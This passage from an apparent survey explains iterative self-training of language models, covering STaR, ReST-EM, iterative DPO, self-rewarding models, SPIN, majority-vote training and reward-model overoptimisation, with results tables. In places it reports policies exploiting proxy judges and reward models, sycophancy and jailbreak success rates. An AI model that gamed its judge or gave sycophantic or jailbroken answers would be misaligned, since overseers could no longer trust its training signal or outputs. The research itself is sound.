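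Iterative DPO with a resetting reference approaches the same policy more slowly. With rewards of 0 and 1, each exact round multiplies the odds of all correct answers by the same factor, so the ratio between the two routes stays fixed while the policy moves toward the limit without reaching it.

Once a model has fitted a problem, further rounds can therefore help only through other problems. Training on solved problems may teach the model to solve new ones, and their solutions then enter the next dataset. Zelikman and colleagues saw this when they trained GPT-J without hints to add numbers. The model generally stayed poor at sums of a given length until it had mastered sums one digit shorter.

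Drawing more samples per problem helps problems the model rarely solves enter the dataset sooner. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ samples is correct with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. With 32 samples, a problem the model solves 2% of the time has a 48% chance of entering the dataset. If training on other problems raises the model's success rate on this one to 5%, the chance in the next round is 81%.

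A developer could instead draw more samples in the first round. With 96 samples, the 2% problem enters with probability 86%, slightly higher than in the second round with 32. In a comparison on maths by Singh and colleagues, one round with three times as many solutions per problem gave 40.3% accuracy, against 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. Since more samples can also bring in hard problems, the advantage of repeated rounds may come from better solutions in later rounds. But the advantage is small, and with 5,000 test problems each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

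### What ReST-EM achieved

Singh and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 language model on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. Test accuracy on MATH rose by 5.9 points for the small model and 6.3 for the large one, and accuracy on APPS rose by 5.6 and 6.4 points. Unlike in the GSM8K experiments of Yuan and colleagues, the larger model gained slightly more, perhaps because these problems were harder and left it more to learn.

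Most of the gain came in the first round. Later rounds helped a little on MATH, but on APPS the second round lowered test accuracy. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily on both, so the model was probably overfitting, and APPS has fewer than a third as many problems as MATH.

Restarting from the original model limits how much of this specialisation carries over. Singh and colleagues also tried continuing from the previous round's model, as ReST does. Results on APPS were similar, but results on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, were clearly worse.

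They also tested whether the model's own solutions were better training data than human ones. On about 5,000 problems with one solution each, fine-tuning on the model's solutions gave higher accuracy. They suggest this is because those solutions are closer to what the model would write anyway. But the small model improved more when fine-tuned on the large model's solutions than on its own, probably because the large model had solved more of the problems.

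Fine-tuning can raise accuracy on single attempts by making a model repeat a few reliable solutions, which would leave less variety for later rounds. But for every $K$ that Singh and colleagues tested, the fine-tuned large model was more likely than the original to solve a problem at least once in $K$ attempts, although the advantage was usually largest with one attempt. The fine-tuned model improved most on problems that the original solved 25% to 75% of the time. It improved less on problems the original solved less often, as one would expect when few correct solutions to them reach the dataset.

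### Using the wrong answers as well

Filtering throws away everything the model got wrong. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, turned the wrong solutions into the dispreferred halves of preference pairs. Their method shares the abbreviation RPO with the reward-aware method of Sun and colleagues but is unrelated to it. In each round, the model writes 20 or 30 solutions per problem, and the developer pairs correct with incorrect ones. The previous round's model is both the starting point and the reference policy. The loss adds a term to DPO:

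$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|},$$

where $|y_w|$ is the length of the correct solution in tokens and $\alpha$ is 1. DPO alone can lower its loss while both solutions become less probable, and the added term pushes the correct one up.

They trained the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on GSM8K, on MATH, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The table gives test accuracy in percent:

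| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Correct solutions only, one round | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| Ordinary DPO, one round | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| DPO with added term, round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |

Including the wrong solutions in training clearly helped on GSM8K. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned on correct solutions alone, the wrong ones also became more probable, by almost as much as the correct ones. The two kinds of solution share most of their wording, and that loss has no term that makes wrong solutions less probable.

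Pang and colleagues also tested whether later rounds helped only because they supplied more data. One round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8% on GSM8K, compared with 78.0% after two rounds. This margin is more convincing than the one in the ReST-EM experiment. But it does not isolate the value of new solutions, because the second round also reset the reference policy, which weakened the overall penalty. The human solution to each problem was also among the candidates for the preferred response, so the GSM8K data was not entirely self-generated.

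The gains shrank from 17.5 points in the first round to 0.5 in the fourth. One cause is that each preference pair needs a wrong answer. If the model solves a problem 98% of the time, a set of 30 samples will include a wrong answer only 45% of the time. On ARC, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000. Pang and colleagues made sampling more random in the later rounds to try to get enough wrong answers.

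The added term does not always help. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that it made iterative DPO worse. Its starting model had gone through three passes of supervised fine-tuning, so it may have needed less help keeping correct solutions probable. Lanchantin and colleagues, who refreshed their data far more often, found that a similar term made little difference.

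### Can a single offline pass be enough?

If most of the gain comes in the first round, a developer might stop there. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, argue that one offline stage can compete with online methods such as GRPO. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 666,000 solutions by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned model then wrote eight solutions to each of 6,068 difficult problems, and another language model compared the final answers with the known ones. They dropped problems whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect, which left about 30,000 solutions, roughly half of them correct. They then trained the model on these for 800 updates without generating new solutions.

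The loss raises the probability of correct solutions and lowers that of incorrect ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i R_i\,\bar\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad R_i = \pm 1,$$

where $\bar\pi_\theta$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Its gradient is proportional to $\bar\pi_\theta$ itself, so the push against a wrong solution weakens as that solution becomes less probable. This may help explain why training stayed stable on such old data, when pushing down bad responses without limit had caused the collapses that Tian and colleagues studied.

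Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.9% on AIME 2024 and from 84.2% to 85.6% on AIME 2025. Each is a math competition exam with 30 problems, so the second gain is less than half a problem. The average response also grew by more than a third on AIME 2024 and by more than half on AIME 2025, so the improved model uses more computation per answer.

These results show that an offline stage can improve a strong model, but how much an online stage would have added is unknown because Lu and colleagues did not train the same model with GRPO. The model had already reached most of its final accuracy after fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Lu and colleagues expect offline training to suit models that are already strong, because it cannot build on solutions that only a later version of the model would find. They leave iterative methods to future work.

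Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, ask how to train on such data without damaging other skills. In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B made up to 32 attempts at each of a set of hard maths problems, and they kept one correct solution per solved problem, as in STaR. Their method, grafting, fine-tunes an earlier version of the model on these solutions and transfers a fraction $\lambda$ of the parameter change to the finished model:

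$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{finished}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{earlier, tuned}} - \theta_{\text{earlier}}).$$

In this experiment, the earlier version was the pre-trained base model. On new hard problems, grafting did about as well as fine-tuning the finished model directly, and on older maths competitions it scored about eight points higher. It also beat on-policy self-distillation, in which the model writes fresh answers and a copy that has seen the solution corrects them token by token. Sampling these answers took about 90% of the time in each update for an 8-billion-parameter model, so avoiding it made training roughly ten times as fast.

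*Retaining by Doing* reduced forgetting by renewing the model's answers. The grafting results suggest that developers can also reduce it by changing where and how strongly they apply an update. But the test of new skills used only about 100 problems, and the older tasks were all maths too. The experiment did not compare grafting with several rounds of STaR.

### Problems the model never solves

A problem without a single correct sample contributes nothing to a filtered dataset, a set of preference pairs or a GRPO update. If the success rate is one in a thousand, a group of eight samples contains a correct solution less than 1% of the time. STaR's hints can help with such problems. They helped GPT-J learn sums of several lengths at once, but on GSM8K they added solutions for only 0.5% of the training problems. The model also needs some initial ability. Zelikman and colleagues could not get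 the loop started with the weaker GPT-2, even on arithmetic.

Developers can also get correct solutions from computation they have already run. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, collected 1,000 problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had failed to solve in 512 attempts, then kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each. Fine-tuning directly on these rare solutions made the model's output much less varied, which hindered the reinforcement learning that followed.

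The PrefixRL method uses the old solutions only as starting points. It cuts each one off at three random places between 40% and 80% of its length. The current model completes the solution from there, and a verifier grades the result. Training updates the model only on its own completion, so the tokens it learns from are on-policy. The model also attempts the original problems from scratch.

Starting partway through a solution makes success common enough to learn from. The improvement carried over to the full problems, even in experiments that trained only on problems with part of the solution given. With the same total computation, including the initial sampling, accuracy on the full training problems ended more than 45 points higher than with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and accuracy on AIME 2025 ended 12 points higher. Partial solutions from a model in another family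 worked about as well.

PrefixRL thus combines very old text with fresh samples. It reduces the number of failed attempts, but it still depends on somebody having found a correct solution, and it still uses compute to generate new completions throughout training.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

Checking the final answer does not check the steps that led to it. Suppose a model reasons its way to the right answer on 10% of five-option questions and guesses on the rest. It will guess correctly on another 18% of the questions, so almost two thirds of the solutions that pass the filter contain no sound reasoning. If the answer is instead a number that a guess would hit 1% of the time, that share drops to about 8%.

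Zelikman and colleagues found solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning in their data for CommonsenseQA, a benchmark where random guessing scores 20%. Some solutions merely asserted that the question implied the answer. On arithmetic, sampling with more randomness made the problem worse, and the written steps gradually lost all meaning, so they preferred hints. Singh and colleagues chose random sampling instead, because hints produced many more solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning in their preliminary experiments. The two studies used different models and tasks, and neither method guarantees sound steps.

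Training can improve accuracy even with faulty solutions in the data, as Pang and colleagues found on ARC, where most questions have four options. But keeping only correct solutions also leaves the dataset with no examples of justified doubt. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that STaR's focus on accuracy often worsens calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

### Why so much of the work stayed with maths and code

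A program that compares numbers scores an answer the same way whichever version of the model wrote it, but a reward model can become less accurate as the policy moves away from the text the reward model was trained on. Gulcehre and colleagues had this problem with ReST. On one translation task, a second round of samples raised the learned reward from 77.8 to 83.1, but human raters gave higher scores when training stopped after one round. They suggest retraining the reward model on human judgements of the latest translations, which would add labelling work to every round.

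Checking also takes little work. One round of ReST-EM on MATH produces 240,000 solutions. At a minute each, people would need 4,000 hours to judge them, and another 4,000 for the next round. A computer can match that many final answers with known ones using very little computation. Running tests on code takes more computation, but still requires no human labour once somebody has written the tests.

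These advantages made maths and code convenient for studying repeated training. Singh and colleagues chose their datasets because a program could mark the answers, and Pang and colleagues wrote that their recipe requires known answers and a clear way to compare responses with them. *Re-ReST* (2024), which applies self-training to language agents, lists as a limitation its dependence on ground-truth feedback, which is often unavailable or unreliable in general language tasks.

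As a result, the experiments provide little evidence about open-ended behaviour. After training on maths or code, PaLM 2 did not get much worse at a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks, but those tasks also have definite answers. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear how their method would perform on instructions without a clear best response. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, training on maths alone improved chat performance only slightly.

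## What can replace ground truth in other domains?

No program can mark a short story or a piece of advice right or wrong, so the loop needs a different judge outside maths and code. That judge can be a group of people, a separate model, or the model being trained. Some judges add new information in every round, while others only reuse what the model or an old dataset already contains.

### People who label every round

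Anthropic described a loop with human judges in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its reward models had become less reliable at high scores, probably because the training data contained few very good answers. The researchers therefore trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers compare its answers. They added these comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models and policies on the combined data, and repeated the process. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Anthropic typically ran such cycles weekly, as did Meta for Llama 2. Meta kept 1.5 million older public comparisons in its data throughout.

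Anthropic tested the effect of newer answers by training two 52-billion-parameter policies on about 44,000 human comparisons each. The first policy's comparisons were mostly between early models' answers. For the second, a third were between those early answers, a third between answers selected as the best of several samples, and a third between answers from the retrained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The number of comparisons was the same, so the gain came from which answers people had compared.

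Later comparisons were harder to predict. Anthropic's final reward model agreed with people on 74% of the early pairs but only 67% of the pairs from retrained policies. As answers improve, the differences between them get smaller, so later rounds may need more labels to improve the reward model by the same amount.

The question annotators are asked also matters. To find weaknesses, Anthropic had asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two responses. From this data, the model could learn what to avoid but not how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request, and a flat refusal was enough for a high score. More comparisons of the same kind would not have fixed this. The researchers planned to ask for the best response instead.

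*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls repeated human labelling effective but expensive and slow. Outsiders also know little about how well it works in large commercial runs. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) notes that the data and training details behind the Claude and Llama 2 results were not fully available to open-source developers.

### Getting more from each human judgement

Choosing pairs carefully can reduce the number of labels needed. For each prompt, Yang and colleagues chose the pair of responses with the smallest gap in implicit reward, then labelled only the half of these pairs with the smallest gaps. Extra labels can also do harm. In a separate test, adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps to 15,000 others lowered the win rate.

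They also tested how to divide 30,000 prompts over three rounds of labelling. The final win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was 13.5% when they used most of the prompts in the first round, 13.1% with equal rounds and 12.1% when they used most in the last. Using more prompts early may help because early labels improve the policy that writes all the later answers. But the differences are small, and the labels came from a reward model instead of people. People would probably take longer to compare two nearly equal answers and disagree about them more often, which would reduce the saving.

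Another way is to ask people for explanations. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) used a cheap proxy judge for most of the training and had an expert correct the judge between rounds. Claude Opus models stood in for the expert. The policies were Qwen3-8B, which wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which planned alignment research experiments. Each proxy judge was a copy of its policy's starting model.

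They first let the expert score every answer during training, which took on the order of 100,000 judgements. The table shows how much of that improvement each cheaper method achieved:

| Judge during training | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy without expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy with a scoring guide based on expert feedback | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Proxy fine-tuned on 3,000 expert judgements, then 1,500 more per round | About 80% | 100% |
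| Proxy fine-tuned on more judgements | 100% (20,000, then 10,000 per round) | 100% (6,000, then 3,000 per round) |

Rewriting the scoring guide after the first round brought little improvement. Fine-tuning kept working over several rounds, but only when the proxy learned from the expert's written feedback. A proxy trained on the scores alone became useless within 200 updates in every round, because the policy learned to exploit it. Written feedback alone worked as well as written feedback and scores together.

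Even the smallest fine-tuning schedule would take people a long time. At ten minutes per text, 1,500 judgements take 250 hours, and the initial 3,000 take another 500. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and they note that a language model is a simplified substitute for experts with real preferences.

### A separate model as the judge

Online AI feedback (OAIF) replaces the human labeller with a language model. As Winata and colleagues describe it, the current policy writes two responses to each prompt, and the judge model is told to choose the better one. The policy then trains on the labelled pair with DPO or a similar loss, and the process repeats at every update. A run of 1,500 updates with 32 pairs each requires 48,000 judgements, which would take people 800 hours at a minute each.

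The same judge can also label a whole round at once, as in iterative DPO. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) describes the OAIF judge as stronger than the model being trained. A stronger judge's labels can convey knowledge that the model lacks.

Asking a judge only which response is better discards how much better it is. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead asks the judge for scores and uses them to weight supervised fine-tuning on the policy's own responses. The paper found that the scores agreed with human judgements more often than the choices did, and that the method outperformed OAIF. GPT-4 Turbo judged some of these comparisons, so part of the gain could reflect preferences that language models share.

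### The model scores its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had one model write the answers and judge them. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. For the judging examples, a model wrote the justifications and scores, and they kept those that ranked answers in the same order as people had. Each round then had four steps:

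1. A fixed chat model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every response three times, giving up to five points for qualities such as relevance, clarity and expertise.
4. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores form a pair for DPO, unless the scores are equal.

Judging a prompt therefore takes twelve scoring passes but no human work. The two rounds used about 4,000 and 7,000 pairs.

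| Training so far | Agreement with human rankings | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers | 65.1% | – | 50.7% |
| Human-written answers and judging examples | 78.7% | 9.9% | 60.3% |
| One self-judged round | 80.4% | 15.4% | 59.3% |
| Two self-judged rounds | 81.7% | 20.4% | 57.7% |

The model became a better judge over the two rounds, although it received no new judging examples. This 3-point improvement is small compared with the 13.6 points gained from the examples based on human rankings. The wording of the judging instructions mattered even more. With a different five-point scale, agreement before the judging examples was only 26.6%.

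The answers won more comparisons in each round, and blind comparisons by the researchers on 50 prompts showed the same trend. However, the average answer became 2.3 times as long, which may have influenced the judges. Performance on school maths fell slightly, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly in maths generally.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler judge, which scores each response by its log-probability under the current model. If the reference resets every round, the exact solution from earlier becomes

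$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)}{\beta}\Big) = \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. Three answers with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 move to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 after one round and to 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02 after two. This helps if the most probable answer is the best one, but otherwise it shifts probability towards a worse answer. A prompted judge can avoid this when the model can pick out good answers that it seldom writes.

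### Reusing the implicit reward

A model trained with DPO already contains a judge, its implicit reward. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use it to label new answers. Their method, DICE, samples 16 responses per prompt and scores each one by how much the last round of training raised its probability:

$$r_t(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|.$$

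The last term penalises the length $|y|$. Without it, the preferred responses in the first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than the others. Chen, Liu and colleagues chose $\alpha$ to make the lengths in each pair as equal as possible, which reduced the average difference to 21 characters. They also mixed some of the original preference pairs into the new data, because the implicit reward is imperfect. Scoring a response requires only its probability under two models, so it takes much less compute than writing out a judgement.

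Without the length penalty and the old pairs, exact training would give $\pi_t \propto \pi_{t-1}\cdot(\pi_{t-1}/\pi_{t-2})$. Each round would repeat the previous round's change, and two rounds would produce the same model as the original DPO training with a third of its KL penalty. Any further benefit has to come from the new samples, the length penalty, or errors left over from the first stage of training.

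Two rounds of training on new samples labelled by the policy raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate by 8.0 points for a Zephyr model, from 12.7%, and by 9.4 points for a Llama 3 model, from 18.2%. One more round on the original pairs added only 0.7 and 2.0 points, and a second such round cut Zephyr's win rate to 5.0%. So new samples can help even when the policy labels them itself, as Zhang, Zhou and Cai found on a smaller scale. But Chen, Liu and colleagues chose $\beta$ for each method by its results on AlpacaEval 2.0, so the reported scores are probably somewhat too high.

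### A dataset answer against the model's own

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which always treats the dataset's answer as better than the model's own. In each round, the latest model answers the dataset's prompts again, each new answer is paired with the dataset's, and the next model is trained on the pairs with a DPO-like loss.

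One of their examples is a question about how people in Southampton commute. The dataset's answer starts with a disclaimer that it has no current data, then suggests buses. The model's answer starts with exact percentages for cars and public transport. Training on this pair discourages the unsupported figures, even though nobody has checked whether they are correct.

In theory, the process settles when the model's answers have the same distribution as those in the dataset, because nothing then distinguishes the two sides of a pair. Using 50,000 prompts, SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model's average on public benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2. Further supervised fine-tuning on the original dataset brought no gain or made the model worse. SPIN therefore has a practical advantage over supervised fine-tuning, even though Swamy and colleagues proved that the two have the same average update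 when SPIN uses a linear loss. Chen, Deng and colleagues used a logistic loss because the linear one has no lower bound.

Each round of SPIN generates only one new answer per prompt, but every prompt must already have a good answer. SPIN also labels the model's answer as worse than the existing one, even when it is better. Yuan, Pang and colleagues note that the method therefore stops being useful once the model writes as well as the people who wrote the dataset.

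### A majority vote among the model's answers

If a question has a short answer that nobody has supplied, agreement among sampled solutions can replace it. *RoiRL* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Vasile, 2025) samples ten solutions to each problem and treats the most common final answer as correct. Its simplest version is the filtering loop from the previous section, with this vote in place of the known answer.

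Voting removes scattered mistakes. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads its errors over many wrong ones, the right answer will usually win. But if it gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, that answer will usually win, and training on it will make it more common.

Arzhantsev and colleagues trained three small models on 400 unlabelled maths problems and tested them on 100 others. They compared RoiRL with test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which uses the same vote but trains online with GRPO. The table gives accuracy in percent:

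| Model | Start, one answer | TTRL, one answer | RoiRL, one answer | Start, vote of 10 | RoiRL, vote of 10 | Start, vote of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 23.9 | 29.8 | 58.7 | 52.0 | 69.0 | 68.0 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 4B | 16.0 | 22.5 | 51.1 | 35.0 | 68.0 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 29.5 | 39.4 | 37.6 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |

For the first two models, a single answer after training was more accurate than a majority vote over ten answers before training. Training therefore did more than teach them to give their former majority answers, perhaps because practice on some problems helped with others. The Llama model improved much less.

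RoiRL ran up to 2.5 times as fast as TTRL, but its advantage in accuracy may depend on the settings. A second version of RoiRL gives solutions that agree with the vote about 22,000 times the weight of the rest, so it learns from almost the same solutions as the simple version. Yet on the Phi model it scored 34.4%, compared with 51.1% for the simple version, which suggests that details such as the effective step size matter a great deal. Voting also requires answers that a program can match, so it cannot judge stories or advice.

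### Consistency between two versions of a prompt

A model sometimes behaves well on a plain request and badly on the same request with extra text. It may agree with a user's wrong opinion (sycophancy) or answer a harmful question hidden in a role-play (a jailbreak). In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) use supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to answer the prompt with extra text as it answered the plain one. This requires one generated answer per prompt and no scores, but people have to supply both versions of each prompt and filter out those that the model handles badly in plain form.

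The researchers, at Google DeepMind, also measured whether fresh targets work better than stale ones. Their fresh targets came from the model they were about to train, and the stale ones from an older model. For sycophancy, the older model was GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table shows how often each model avoided sycophancy, followed by its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, both in percent:

| Model | Before training | Stale targets | Fresh targets |
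|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

Fresh targets matched or beat stale ones throughout, and the stale ones badly damaged Gemini's general knowledge. But GPT-3.5 Turbo was also a much weaker model from another company, so age alone cannot explain the difference.

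For jailbreaks, the stale targets came from the previous generation of the same model family, and the results were mixed. On one set of harmful requests, jailbreaks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash 68% of the time before training, 11% after training on stale targets and 3% after training on fresh ones. For the small Gemma 3 model, stale targets worked much better, with jailbreaks succeeding 4% of the time, compared with 34% for fresh targets. Stale targets also made Gemini more willing than fresh targets did to answer harmless requests that looked dangerous. MMLU scores were 0.5 to 1.6 points lower with stale targets for all three models.

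These experiments do not show how often to renew the targets, because Irpan and colleagues generated fresh ones only once, before a single pass of training. The data were also off-policy from the first update, because the model wrote each answer in response to one prompt and learned to give it in response to another.

### Good answers that the model never writes

The usual loop compares only answers that the model already produces, so even a perfect judge cannot reward a good answer that the model almost never writes. With eight samples per round, an answer with a probability of one in a million needs about 87,000 rounds to have a 50% chance of appearing. The problem gets worse as the model's entropy falls during training. Anthropic therefore had crowdworkers compare answers from several versions of its policy at once. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General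 Preference Model* (2024) compares pairs of responses, one from each of two policies.

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, study exploration when no score can represent people's preferences. A group of raters may prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no answer is best. They therefore aim for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy, after a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

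They prove that, in a constructed case, the number of comparisons the standard iterative method needs grows exponentially with $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.01$, there is still at least an even chance that the policy has made no useful progress after about nine billion comparisons. With $\beta = 0.1$, the proven minimum number of comparisons is too small to matter. The result is therefore a concern mainly when the penalty is weak, which allows the best policy to differ greatly from the reference.

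Their method, ENPO, adds a second policy, the explorer. Each round works as follows:

1. An earlier version of the main policy and the explorer each write one response per pair. The judge compares these responses with answers from the current main policy.
2. The main policy trains on the results, with an extra term that keeps its own recent answers probable and so limits how far it moves.
3. The developer chooses a new explorer. It should favour answers on which the main policy and some alternative policy still disagree, even though both fit the existing comparisons.

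The third step directs new judgements to the places where old ones settle least. ENPO's guarantee has no exponential dependence on $1/\beta$, but the number of samples it needs per round grows with the cube of the round number. Finding the best explorer exactly is also impractical for a language model, so Nan and colleagues tested a simplified version, DENPO, on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They trained for three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with a fixed reward model as the judge. INPO is the standard iterative method, and the figures are average win rates over three runs:

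| Method | Step size | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| INPO | Default | 45.8% | 50.8% |
| DENPO | Default | 44.3% | 50.7% |
| INPO | 8 times default | 26.8% | 17.7% |
| DENPO | 8 times default | 47.9% | 55.1% |

DENPO outperformed INPO only at step sizes larger than the default, where INPO ended up worse than the starting model. The comparison added the stabilising term and the explorer together, so it cannot separate their effects, but this pattern is better evidence for the stabilising term. The experiment also did not test the cyclic preferences that motivated the theory, because the judge's preferences came from scores, which cannot produce cycles.

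### Which judges add information?

The data processing inequality from earlier separates the judges into those that bring in outside information and those that do not:

| Judge | What it returns | Main cost per round | Outside information about the new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Choices or written feedback | Hours or weeks of labelling | Their opinion, and anything they look up |
| Separate model trained on other data | Choices or scores | A model call per pair or response | What that model learned elsewhere |
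| Reward model trained only on the original pairs | Scores | A model call per response | None |
| The model itself, with scoring instructions | Scores | Several model calls per response | None |
| DPO's implicit reward | Scores | Two probability calculations per response | None |
| SPIN's fixed rule | The dataset's answer always wins | One new answer per prompt | None |
| Majority vote | The most common answer | Extra solutions per problem | None |
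| Consistency with the plain prompt | A target answer | One answer per prompt | None |

Over many rounds, a separate model adds less than people can, because its knowledge stays fixed while the policy changes. New answers can draw out more of that knowledge without adding to it.

The judges without outside information can still improve a model by making better use of what it already knows. In RoiRL, for example, the model's single answers became more accurate than its earlier votes. These judges are weak at catching mistakes that the model makes consistently, such as the invented citations in the earlier medical example, which a person could look up.

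## What goes wrong over repeated rounds?

Iterative training often improves a model for two or three rounds and then stalls or makes it worse. Sometimes the model has learned most of what it can from its data. *ImProver 2* (2026) gives this explanation for a model trained to rewrite formal proofs. The model's results peaked in the second or third round, depending on the measure of proof quality. In more harmful cases, training amplifies the judge's errors, makes the model's answers less varied, or damages its ability to produce its own training targets.

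### How selection favours the judge's errors

Suppose a model writes 16 equally good answers, and the judge's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. On average, the highest score will be about 1.8 too high and the lowest about 1.8 too low, even though the judge has no overall bias. A preference pair made from these two answers will show a gap of about 3.5, although the answers are equally good.

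If the answers also differ in true quality, selection favors both better answers and overrated ones. When quality has a standard deviation of 1, the chosen answer is on average 1.25 better than the rest and overrated by 1.25. When quality varies half as much, the chosen answer is only 0.4 better and overrated by 1.6. Selection therefore becomes less reliable as a model's answers become more alike. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeated training on answers selected by reward raises the average reward and shrinks its variance towards zero, so in later rounds the differences between the judge's scores may come mostly from its own errors.

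A judge's errors usually have patterns, such as a preference for long or confident answers. The answers it selects then share the overrated feature, training makes that feature more common, and the next round selects for it again. Random errors, by contrast, would mostly cancel out over thousands of prompts, because they share no pattern that a model could learn.

An experiment in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* shows how far a constant bias can push a model. Each cycle used DPO with the latest model's answers as the preferred ones and the original model's as the rejected ones. When training continued from the latest model, traits such as superstitious optimism grew stronger, and in some runs they became extreme. The answers stayed fairly coherent, but in one example the sentences had become very short by the fourth cycle.

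### Four rounds with new labels

Developers can correct the reward model by retraining it on labels collected for each round's answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this method over four rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for human labellers. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, the gold model labelled the pairs, and a new 70-million-parameter reward model learned from the labels. PPO then trained the policy against this new reward model for 6,000 steps. Most settings had eight runs with different random seeds.

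In the first round, the gold score fell sharply once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200, and eventually became negative. In the fourth round, policies restarted from the initial model kept positive gold scores even at high divergence. The zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, so the difference between the rounds matters more than the sign. Gains faded after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The KL penalty was very weak ($\beta = 0.0001$), so a divergence of 200 reduced the reward by only 0.02. A stronger penalty would probably have reduced the damage in the first round.

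Training the reward model on all rounds' preference data helped most, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. By the fourth round, this meant four times as much data as the latest labels alone. When Wolf and colleagues drew equal shares from every round and kept the total fixed, the result was only slightly better than with the latest data. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having more labels. Averaging the old and new reward models was no substitute for pooling the data at 70 million parameters, but at 160 million, averaging their scores or using the lowest score came close.

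Results also depended on where each round's policy started. Restarting from the initial model was the most robust choice because it discarded the damage done in the previous round, but it also discarded any useful progress, which limits how far the policy can improve. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, which left the policy with too little variety to find better answers. Policies that started partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy improved steadily on average, but this did not fix the worst runs.

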